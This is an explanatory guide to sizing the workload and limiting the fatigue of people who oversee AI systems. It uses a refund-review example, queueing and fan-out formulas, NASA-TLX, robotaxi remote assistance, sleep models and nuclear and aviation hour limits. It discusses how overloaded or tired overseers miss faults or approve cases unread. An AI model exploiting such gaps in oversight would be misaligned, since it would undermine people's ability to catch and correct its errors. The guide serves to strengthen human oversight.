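The amount of work a deployer assigns to an overseer affects how many faults the overseer catches. Mental workload is the demand of a task relative to the person's mental capacity. An overseer with too much work starts skipping checks, and one with too little starts thinking about something else. A deployer can predict much of this from a few timings before anyone begins the job, but it should also measure the workload afterward because people don't behave exactly as the formulas predict.

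### Time required and time available

The simplest way to predict workload is to compare the time the work requires with the time available. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. That leaves less than 15 seconds to read each answer, compare it with the sample solution and judge the points, so this calculation would have predicted that checking every answer would go badly. Participants often tried to do so anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases.

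Engineers define utilisation as the time required divided by the time available. In the refund example, 30 risky refunds an hour at 90 seconds each take 45 minutes, so utilisation is 75%. At 45 refunds an hour, each hour's refunds take 67.5 minutes, so utilisation is 112.5% and the backlog grows by five refunds an hour. By the end of a 12-hour shift, 60 refunds are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 90 minutes.

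Refunds also wait when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive unevenly. Queueing theory gives the average wait for the simplest case:

average wait = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Risky refunds per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
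| 45 | 112% | Grows without limit |

The formula holds for one overseer who takes refunds in order of arrival and never pauses. Refunds must arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Handling times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be half as long. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, so the table shows the pattern more reliably than the exact minutes. For example, going from 30 refunds an hour to 36 adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait.

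A faulty refund that takes ten minutes to handle also leaves a backlog. If refunds arrive at 30 an hour and the overseer can review 40, five arrive during those ten minutes and catching up takes half an hour. At 36 an hour, six arrive and catching up takes an hour and a half, because the overseer can clear only four extra refunds an hour. After a few such backlogs, an overseer has a reason not to look too closely at the next odd refund.

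The formula treats the 90 seconds as fixed, but people speed up when they see a queue. If an overseer receives 45 refunds an hour and no backlog forms, checks are taking 80 seconds or less on average, although the task analysis found that a proper check takes 90. The overseer has probably stopped opening some of the records, but a manager who looks only at the queue would conclude that the overseer is coping.

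Even the 75% is optimistic, because it leaves out breaks and the routine refunds that the same person is supposed to watch. If the overseer takes an hour of breaks in a 12-hour shift and nobody covers, the same 360 refunds have to fit into 11 hours, and utilisation rises to 82%.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Some overseers supervise several systems that mostly run on their own, such as coding agents or delivery robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate for this case in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with it:

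fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 5. The other four agents keep working while the overseer deals with one.

This overstates what a person can do. Five agents that each need 3 minutes in every 15 keep the overseer busy 100% of the time, and the arrangement works only if they ask for help strictly in turn. When two ask at once, one of them waits. The overseer also needs time to notice the request and to recall what that agent was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008):

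fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits 3 minutes, the fan-out in the example drops from 5 to 3. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator had lost track of what was going on.

The corrected formula still has two weaknesses for AI oversight. It misses silent mistakes, because it counts only the occasions when a system signals that it needs attention. It also gives a very high fan-out for an overseer who approves everything at a glance, because that person's interaction time is very short. The interaction time should come from overseers who have shown that they catch faults.

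Some of the few public staffing figures come from robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. This ratio is calculated from the two published numbers, because Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. The agents answer questions sent when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, usually within seconds, but they do not watch the cars. The car can reject their advice, and according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

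Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 43 cars per agent is too many, because that depends on how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose this. As a rough limit, if each request took 30 seconds and agents were to be busy no more than 75% of the time, each car could need help at most once every 29 minutes.

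An average of this kind is little help in predicting the workload on a bad day. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to the congestion, and the company paused its service in the area.

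The queue formula cannot predict such a day because it assumes that requests are independent, and here one event set off many at once. Delays also caused further delays. A commentary from CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The retailer has an equivalent risk. One faulty software update could send the overseers thousands of refunds in an afternoon, most of them wrong.

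### Asking overseers how hard the work is

Timings do not measure how much effort a check takes, so researchers also ask the people who do it. They most often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked.

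Here is an invented score for a refund overseer after a busy shift:

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, searching and deciding | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | How the task went (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
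| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | | 15 | 1,040 |

The weighted score is 1,040 ÷ 15, or about 69. Many researchers leave out the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which is 55 here. In a review of the questionnaire's first 20 years, Hart (2006) found that some studies comparing the two versions favoured the weighted one, some favoured the plain one and some found no difference. A deployer can use either but has to keep to one, since they can give different scores for the same shift.

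The separate ratings are often more useful than the total. A temporal demand rating of 85 suggests looking at how fast refunds arrive. If frustration had been the highest rating, the deployer might first check for slow records or an unclear refund policy.

A single question takes seconds, so it is easier to ask after every session than six ratings and 15 choices. In *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure*, Kovesdi (2024) tested a short form with one seven-point question about workload and one about situation awareness. Ten licensed operators from three nuclear plants took part. An operator who gives a low rating then ticks the likely causes, such as the interface, the procedures or the training. Answers to the workload question correlated only moderately (0.4) with those on an older one-question difficulty scale.

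Kovesdi also checked whether the longer questionnaires gave consistent answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the workload items scored fairly well (0.79) and the situation awareness items scored poorly (0.48). This may be because people find it hard to report on conditions they are not aware of. Ten operators are too few to settle the matter, but the explanation is plausible for AI oversight too, since overseers can report feeling rushed but not the faults they failed to notice.

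### Measuring workload during the task

Questionnaires come after the work and depend on memory. Researchers have other measures that run alongside it.

A secondary task is a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. The person responds quickly if the main task leaves spare capacity, and more slowly or not at all if it doesn't. Because the extra job adds work, it is a poor choice where a missed fault does real damage. A deployer can sometimes instead time a job the overseer already does, such as answering routine messages from colleagues.

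Bodily measures require no answers from the overseer, but they react to many things besides workload.

| Measure | What it can detect | How it intrudes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the work felt, and in what way | A few minutes after the task | People use the scales differently |
| One question | How demanding the work felt overall | A few seconds | Does not show the source of the demand |
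| Secondary task | Spare capacity | Competes with the main task | People may neglect either task |
| Heart rate and its variability | Effort and arousal | A watch or chest strap | Movement, stress and caffeine also change it |
| Pupil size, blinks and gaze | Effort, and where the person looks | Special glasses or a camera | Light changes pupil size, and looking is not noticing |
| Electrical activity of the brain | Changes in effort or alertness from second to second | Electrodes on the head | Movement disturbs it, and each person needs calibration |

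These measures often disagree, partly because they capture different things. If an overseer's ratings climb through the shift while the catch rate holds steady, the overseer is probably compensating with extra effort and has little capacity left for a sudden rush. If the ratings are low and the catch rate is falling, the overseer may be bored or approving refunds unread. A fast pulse with low ratings may only mean that the overseer has just climbed the stairs. Heart measures may also fail to reflect performance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, they did not differ between the defects that people resolved and those they missed.

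An overseer's job is to catch faults, so whether the workload is acceptable should depend on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Other measures help to explain a bad result or predict one. For most deployers, these are a short questionnaire and the timestamps that the software already records. Electrodes and eye-tracking glasses are mainly for laboratories.

### Setting a local limit

No single workload rating marks the point at which every overseer has too much to do. Two people can do the same work equally well and rate it 45 and 70 because they use the scale differently. A rating of 60 may go with excellent detection in one job and poor detection in another. How many misses are tolerable also depends on how serious a miss would be, which workload scales don't measure.

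Utilisation has the same problem. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect simulated missiles in flight, and performance got worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. That is a reasonable starting point for planning, and it suggests that the refund overseer's 75% is already high. But the figure comes from one military task, which differs from reading refund histories.

A deployer can find its own workload limit by experiment. It first sets criteria, such as a catch rate of at least 80%, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and an average wait of at most ten minutes. Its overseers then work at several rates, such as 20, 30, 36 and 45 refunds an hour, for as long as they would on a normal day, with faults planted among the refunds. The limit is the highest rate at which the overseers meet all the criteria, less a margin for bad days.

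If a team meets the criteria at 30 items an hour with typical NASA-TLX scores near 55, and fails them at 36 with scores near 65, a score of about 60 is a useful warning sign for that team. That threshold doesn't carry over to another team or another screen, and a major change to the AI system is a reason to repeat the experiment.

To reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 71%, a deployer needs about 350 planted faults at each review speed. At the natural frequency of one fault in 500 refunds, that would take 175,000 refunds. Planting one in 50 cuts this to 17,500, or 583 hours of work at 30 an hour. However, people will probably catch more faults when faults are less rare. The results can still show which speed is too fast, but they will probably overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. A small deployer can expect to detect only a large drop, and should choose a wider margin.

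### Too little to do and too much of the same

A low workload can be a problem, partly because research on vigilance shows that attention drifts when little happens. Repetition is a separate problem that can affect busy people too.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI chat assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of these conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

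The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how to do the task. They still disliked it, calling it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one tutor described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Some also found the long conversations tiring to read. They could not tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality first.

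After the first workshop, the researchers altered the screen and used the tutors' feedback once to revise the assistant's instructions. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, and a shared page let them discuss odd cases. The tutors liked both but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Their ratings of how tolerable the work was fell somewhat over the term, perhaps because exams were approaching. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour.

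The study found that oversight can be dull, but it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether dullness lets mistakes through. It also covered only eight people on one course, who had the new screen for about three weeks. Still, few researchers have followed overseers in a real job for so long, and the result points to a gap in the standard measures. NASA-TLX has no scale for boredom, so a tutor who finds the load moderate and the work pointless could return a healthy score. A deployer should therefore ask about monotony separately.

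If overseers pick the conversations that interest them, the dull ones go unread, a problem the tutors had no reason to notice with this filter. A fault in a dull conversation does as much harm as any other, so a safer version would let overseers choose part of their work and assign the rest at random.

### How the AI system changes the amount of review

The number of cases that need a person depends on both the AI system and the deployer's rules, and a system's accuracy predicts it poorly. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit cases. In each case, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system then gave a verdict and a confidence level. A rule accepted the verdict if the confidence was high enough and otherwise sent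 the case to a clinician.

The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. They wanted 76% of the final verdicts to be right, with enough margin to rule out luck. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Using Sonnet 5 would therefore mean 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits, which would save 16 hours of a clinician's time if each review took ten minutes.

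The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 assigned higher confidence to the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A system with better separation can still need more review at a particular target if it uses only a few confidence levels, because the threshold can then move only in large steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus separated its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 but needed nearly twice as much review (61.9% against 33.9%), because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

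No clinicians reviewed cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and they say their results depend on this assumption. Their figures imply that Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right in only about 68% of the cases they received, while GPT-5.4, which sends reviewers more cases, would need them to be right in about 81%.

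That combination is hard to achieve. Reviewers get the cases where the system's confidence was lowest, which are probably harder than average, and a reviewer with 392 cases has less time for each than one with 296. Assuming a fixed 90% reviewer accuracy ignores both effects. A deployer should measure its reviewers' accuracy at the workload they will actually have. It should also recalculate staffing after every model change, because an update that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged can still raise the number of reviews by a third.

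### Reducing the load

If the load is too high, the deployer can ask overseers for fewer decisions, group similar ones, add people or limit what comes in.

An overseer who reviews fewer decisions has more time for each. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 57 of 10,000 refunds. An overseer could spend ten minutes on each flagged refund and finish in under ten hours, while checking all 10,000 at 90 seconds each would take 250 hours. However, the overseer would not see the three or four faults that the classifier misses. Underload is also a risk, because an overseer who used to receive 30 refunds an hour would now receive about one every six hours. To avoid underload, one person would have to cover the flagged refunds from several queues or combine this review with other work.

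When people check an agent's long task less often, they need to choose carefully when to check. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In half of them, the original mistake came within the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure usually came much later. A person who checks only the finished result would often find that the agents had built most of their work on an early mistake. Checking after the first fifth of the run, and again before any irreversible step, would suit this pattern better.

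In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees that evidence has something concrete to judge. The study is a limited guide to staffing because an AI model did the annotation. The sample also contained only failures, so it does not show how often such checks would interrupt sound work.

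Batching means handling similar cases together. Several of the tutors wanted this so that they could give feedback once for a group of similar conversations. Suppose five refunds raise the same policy question. The overseer can decide and act once for all five, which saves 80 of the 450 seconds and brings the average down to 74 seconds. Utilisation at 30 an hour falls from 75% to 62%. The saving is smaller than it might seem because the overseer still has to read each request, compare it with its own records and confirm each payment. If batching saves much more than this, the overseer has probably stopped opening the records. Batching also means that a wrong decision applies to five refunds instead of one.

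Adding people helps most when they share a queue. With 45 refunds an hour, one overseer falls further behind, but two who share the queue keep the average wait to about 40 seconds. Sharing helps even when the work per person stays the same. Two overseers with separate queues, each receiving 30 refunds an hour, have an average wait of 4.5 minutes. If they share a single queue of 60 an hour, the wait falls to about 1.9 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Under the same assumptions as before, this requires only a change to the software.

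More staff cannot absorb a surge like the one in San Francisco, so the deployer also needs to limit how much work comes in. The robotaxi company Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre, according to its letter to Markey. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

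The deployer needs a default for cases that arrive when the overseers are already at their limit. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, designs them to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request. For the retailer, the safe default is to hold the refund and tell the customer about the delay. Approving the excess automatically would clear the queue, but it would remove the check just when a fault in the agents is most likely to be causing the surge. A default can also do harm, as when robotaxis stood waiting in San Francisco, so the deployer has to work out what happens when hundreds of cases fall back on it at once.

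## Assessing and limiting fatigue

An overseer with a manageable queue can still be too tired to check it properly. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused mainly by lost sleep, the time of day, and long or demanding work.

Sleep loss can come from one very short night or build up over many slightly short ones, and only sleep repairs it. The body clock also lowers alertness in the early hours of the morning, even in people who have slept well. Moving the work to another hour, or to someone for whom it is daytime, avoids this. Continuous mental work tires even a well-rested person in the middle of the morning, and a break or a different task helps. This kind of fatigue may explain part of the fall in the catch rate during Anthropic's test sessions.

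A deployer can get a first idea of what is causing fatigue from when its overseers miss faults. Misses that rise late in every session point to continuous work, misses from the start of a 4 a.m. session suggest the time of day, and misses that increase over a week of early starts suggest lost sleep. On a night shift, all three causes usually combine. A ten-minute break will do little for an overseer who slept four hours and is working at 5 a.m.

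### Predicting fatigue from a roster

Most fatigue models build on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. Process S is a pressure to sleep that rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is the body clock, a daily rhythm that favours wakefulness by day and sleep by night, however long the person has been awake. People are sleepiest when sleep pressure is high and the body clock is near its low point.

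On a scale from 0 to 1, with t in hours, sleep pressure changes like this:

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S at waking) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S at bedtime × e^(−t/4.2)

Borbély published the two constants with Serge Daan and Domien Beersma in 1984. An overseer who sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 every night wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09 and goes to bed with 0.62. If they stay up for a first night shift, the pressure reaches 0.73 at 05:00, only a little higher than at bedtime, but the body clock is then near its low point. Sleeping from 19:00 to 21:00 before the shift would lower the 05:00 figure to 0.57 but would not move the body clock.

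Biomathematical models apply such equations to a whole roster. A planner enters the start and end of each shift, and the software estimates when people will sleep in between. For each hour, it combines sleep pressure, the state of the body clock and usually sleep inertia (the grogginess just after waking) into a fatigue score, then marks the hours in which the score passes a chosen limit. The planner can then compare two rosters before anyone works them. US regulators used such models in a 2011 rule for passenger railroads. According to Safety+Health's *Rule establishes hours-of-service requirements for railroad workers*, the rule treats day and night work differently and requires railroads to submit certain schedules for approval.

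The models are less accurate when people sleep slightly too little for a long time. If the overseer starts sleeping five hours a night, sleep pressure at waking in the equations above rises to 0.21 after the first short night and 0.22 after the second, then stops rising. In experiments, performance keeps getting worse for longer. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003) argued in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* that better constants would not solve this. They proposed another factor, a slow adaptation to short sleep that takes days or weeks to develop and to fade.

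A manager also cannot use a roster model to identify which overseer is unfit tonight. The model gives everyone on the same shifts the same score, even if one of them was up until four with a baby. People who lose the same amount of sleep are also impaired to different degrees, and Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that this vulnerability behaves like a stable personal trait. The score is not the probability that an overseer will miss a fault. A deployer could learn how the two are related only by comparing scores with its own overseers' catch rates.

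### Testing a person's fatigue

The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) measures how quickly and steadily a person reacts. In the version that Belenky and colleagues used, the person watches a display for ten minutes, and a counter appears at irregular intervals of 2 to 10 seconds and counts up in milliseconds. The person presses a button as fast as possible, which stops the counter and shows the reaction time. A response that takes longer than 500 milliseconds is a lapse. Researchers also convert each reaction time to a speed (1,000 divided by the time in milliseconds) and report the average, because a few very slow responses distort average speed less than average reaction time.

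*The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention* tested the reactions of 24 people after a normal night's sleep of 7.8 hours and after a night of 5.0 hours. After the shorter night, their average speed fell from 4.14 to 3.71 responses per second (reaction times of about 242 and 270 milliseconds), and they had more lapses. The test is useful because it reacts strongly to lost sleep and, according to Belenky and colleagues, results improve little with practice. The 28-millisecond delay itself is trivial to an overseer who spends 90 seconds on a refund, and a good result doesn't show that the overseer can recognise a duplicate refund. A deployer should compare each overseer's result with that person's own rested results, since some people are faster than others.

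The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single rating from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) and takes only a few seconds to complete. In the same experiment, the average rating on arrival rose from 3.0 to 5.1 after the short night. Ratings can also depend on the time of day. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* followed young men through a week of short nights. By the fourth day, their morning ratings had risen from 3.3 to 5.4, but their evening ratings had not risen significantly. A deployer that asked only its evening shift might wrongly conclude that everyone was rested.

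Sleep records come from a diary or from a wrist device that infers sleep from movement. They can reveal a run of short nights that a single rating would miss. Hours in bed are a poor substitute for hours slept. Belenky and colleagues' volunteers slept for only 6.3 of the 7 hours they spent in bed. Sleep records also intrude on private life, so a deployer should ask only for what it will use, such as the hours slept over the last two days.

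With self-declaration, overseers tell a supervisor when they are too tired to work safely. This can catch problems that a roster doesn't show, such as a night spent with a sick child. It depends on overseers noticing that they are impaired and being able to report it without losing pay or standing.

### Why people misjudge their own fatigue

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 days, and others went without sleep for three nights. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, performance worsened on every task over the two weeks. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first, then only slightly, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most participants were largely unaware that their performance was declining.

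In the experiment, two weeks of six-hour nights raised lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) to the level seen after one night without sleep. Only the group limited to four hours a night reached the level seen after two. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that writers often merge the two groups and report that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

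Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues also found that lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, about 2.2 hours over that limit, which adds up to about 30 excess hours over two weeks. For four hours in bed, the total is about 58. These totals are close to the roughly 24 hours added by one sleepless night and the 48 added by two, so the calculation roughly agrees with the test results.

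Belenky and colleagues found a similar gap between how sleepy people felt and how well they performed. They assigned 66 volunteers, all licensed to drive commercial vehicles, to 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed for seven days, followed by three nights of 8 hours. The 5-hour group became slower and had more lapses but did not rate themselves sleepier. The 3-hour group did feel sleepier. After the recovery nights their ratings returned to normal, but their reactions were still slower than at the start. An overseer who feels fine after a long weekend may therefore still be impaired by earlier sleep loss.

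The experiments differ on whether performance eventually levels off. In Belenky and colleagues' study, the 5-hour group's speed seemed to settle at a lower level within the week. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared 5 hours of sleep with 6.5 over two weeks. Lapses increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase more than doubled in the 5-hour group but hardly changed in the 6.5-hour group. A one-week trial of a new roster could therefore miss a later, faster rise in lapses.

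All of this evidence comes from laboratories, and most of it from simple tasks. Belenky and colleagues also banned caffeine during their study. Overseers with coffee and interesting cases may perform better, at least for a while, but there is little reason to think that they judge their own fatigue better. A supervisor should believe an overseer who reports being too tired, but treat a report of feeling fine as weak evidence.

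### Work-hour limits at US nuclear plants

Because people judge their own fatigue poorly, US nuclear regulation combines fixed limits on work hours with checks on individual workers. *Work hours*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the limits for operators and other staff whose work affects safety or security.

| What the rule covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Work in any 24 hours | 16 hours |
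| Work in any 48 hours | 26 hours |
| Work in any 7 days | 72 hours |
| Break between work periods | At least 10 hours, or 8 if a crew is changing schedule |
| Longer break | At least 34 hours in any 9 days |
| Work over the longer term | A minimum number of days off, or an average of at most 54 hours a week over up to six weeks |

The limits all apply at once, so someone who works a 16-hour day can work only 10 more hours within the same 48. Six 12-hour shifts in a week reach the 72-hour limit, but nobody can work that schedule every week, because the long-term rule also applies. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average 2.5 days off a week, which leaves 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours.

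The 54-hour alternative dates from 2011. According to NRC (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had objected that the days-off rule harmed workers' quality of life and impeded "many safety-beneficial practices". Plants now have more freedom in scheduling days off, but the average is a poor guide to the hours worked in any single week.

The refund overseer's schedule of four 12-hour shifts a week would be legal at a nuclear plant. It could still be a bad idea, because the legal limits are only maximums and are the same for night and day shifts. A separate clause requires plants to schedule work so that the length, frequency and order of shifts do not cause impairment, but it lets them choose how.

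A plant can waive the limits when the extra work is necessary to prevent or deal with a threat to safety or security, but a supervisor first has to assess the worker face to face. Once a year, the plant also has to review everyone who received more than one waiver or averaged more than 54 hours a week, and consider whether it has enough staff. A retailer could use the same test, since an overseer needing permission for overtime every month is evidence that it has too few overseers.

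eCFR's *Fatigue assessments* describes the checks on individuals. Four situations call for one:

- somebody observes that a worker is not alert enough to work safely;
- a worker declares that he or she is unfit because of fatigue, unless the plant gives that person a break of at least ten hours;
- an event occurs that requires drug and alcohol testing;
- a worker returns after one of the first two kinds of assessment with less than ten hours' break.

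A trained supervisor or fitness-for-duty specialist asks about recent and accumulated sleep loss and the time of day. Whoever reported the worker's lack of alertness may not conduct the assessment. After an event, anyone who directed the work on site or approved a waiver for it may not conduct it either. The plant then decides whether to require a break or other conditions before the worker resumes work.

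The clause most useful to other industries bars a plant from concluding that a worker is not impaired by fatigue solely because the worker stayed within the hour limits. Similarly, if a refund overseer approves an obvious duplicate at 4 a.m., the enquiry should still consider fatigue even if the overseer's hours were legal.

The numerical limits were still in force in July 2026, but an amendment in March let plants licensed under a new framework conduct fatigue assessments remotely, with a trained person beside the worker. In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed extending this option to existing plants. It would also let a plant use alternative limits for up to 60 days when outside conditions, such as severe weather or an epidemic, force staff to stay on site. Plants would stop sending the NRC annual fatigue reports but would keep the records for inspection.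 The NRC argues that waivers have been few and have decreased since 2009. The package was still a proposal in mid-September, according to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026).

The current rules already allow exceptions. The NRC let some workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan use the looser limits for reactor outages during March and April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026).

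A separate proposal for very small reactors goes further, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It would let an operator design its own fitness programme if the reactor would stay within a radiation limit without human action, or if a credible human error could not cause it to exceed that limit. The principle applies well to AI oversight. If every risky refund is held until someone checks it, an absent overseer is fairly harmless because customers merely wait, but the hold gives no protection against a tired overseer who clicks "approve".

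### Monitoring fatigue in aviation and rail

US airline rules take more account of the body clock. Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations sets the maximum duty period for an ordinary passenger crew at 9 to 14 hours, depending on when the period starts and how many flights it includes. The shortest limits apply to crews that start after midnight. Before each flight, pilots must also state that they are fit for duty.

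An airline that wants to exceed these limits needs approval for a fatigue risk management system. It must show that the system protects against fatigue at least as well as the limits do. The system must include a policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, fatigue monitoring, incident reporting and an evaluation of how well the system works.

For a new long route, an airline might start with a biomathematical model to predict when fatigue will be highest. Crew volunteers would then wear wrist devices, rate their sleepiness and take short reaction tests on actual flights. If the results were poor, the airline would change the departure time, add a pilot or lengthen the rest period, and measure again. This can reveal problems that an hour limit misses, such as a hotel where crews can't sleep during the day. But the process requires expertise and honest reports, and because the airline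 collecting the data may profit from longer duties, someone independent has to be able to reject its conclusions.

US rail has taken a similar approach. FreightWaves' *FRA requiring railroads to submit worker fatigue management plans* describes a rule requiring the largest freight railroads, Amtrak and commuter railroads to include fatigue plans in their safety programmes. The Federal Railroad Administration reviews the plans every year and audits them periodically, but it declined to prescribe particular measures.

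Most AI deployers are too small for a full system like this. They can still keep a fixed limit as a backstop and monitor a few things within it, such as sleepiness ratings, fatigue reports and missed faults by hour of the shift.

### The "brain fry" survey

Little research on fatigue deals with AI oversight itself. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. Some described a "buzzing" feeling or a mental fog.

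Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Heavy oversight was associated with more mental effort and fatigue, and the trade publication Allwork.Space reports that workers with brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue. Using AI to replace repetitive tasks was associated with less burnout, but not with less mental fatigue.

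These results fit what a human-factors engineer would expect, but they cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because the survey was cross-sectional and questioned each person only once. Workers who are already tired may hand more of their work to AI, or demanding jobs may lead to both heavy AI use and fatigue.

An invented example shows how strong that last effect could be. Suppose that 30% of people in hectic jobs and 5% of people in calm jobs have brain fry, whether or not they oversee AI. If 60% of heavy overseers and 20% of other workers have hectic jobs, then 20% of heavy overseers and 10% of other workers will have brain fry. Brain fry would be twice as common among heavy overseers even though overseeing AI had no effect on it.

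The survey also relies on self-reports. Respondents reported whether they had ever had brain fry, so one bad afternoon counts as much as months of exhaustion. Because the definition names AI as the cause, they also had to judge for themselves whether AI was responsible. People who feel worn out may also remember more oversight and more mistakes than others do. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that better management can solve. Its claims also vary in strength. BCG writes in one notice that brain fry "can increase employee errors", but in its summary of the article it writes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

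The survey is a good reason to ask overseers about mental fatigue, but a poor basis for setting their hours. A deployer could learn more by randomly assigning overseers to different session lengths and comparing their catch rates and sleepiness ratings.

### A roster for the refund overseers

The retailer's overseers now work alone for 12 hours, reviewing 30 risky refunds an hour while also watching the routine ones. A better roster would have three overseers on each of two eight-hour shifts, 07:00 to 15:00 and 15:00 to 23:00. They would change places every half hour.

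| Half hour starting | Reviews risky refunds | Watches routine refunds | Away from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
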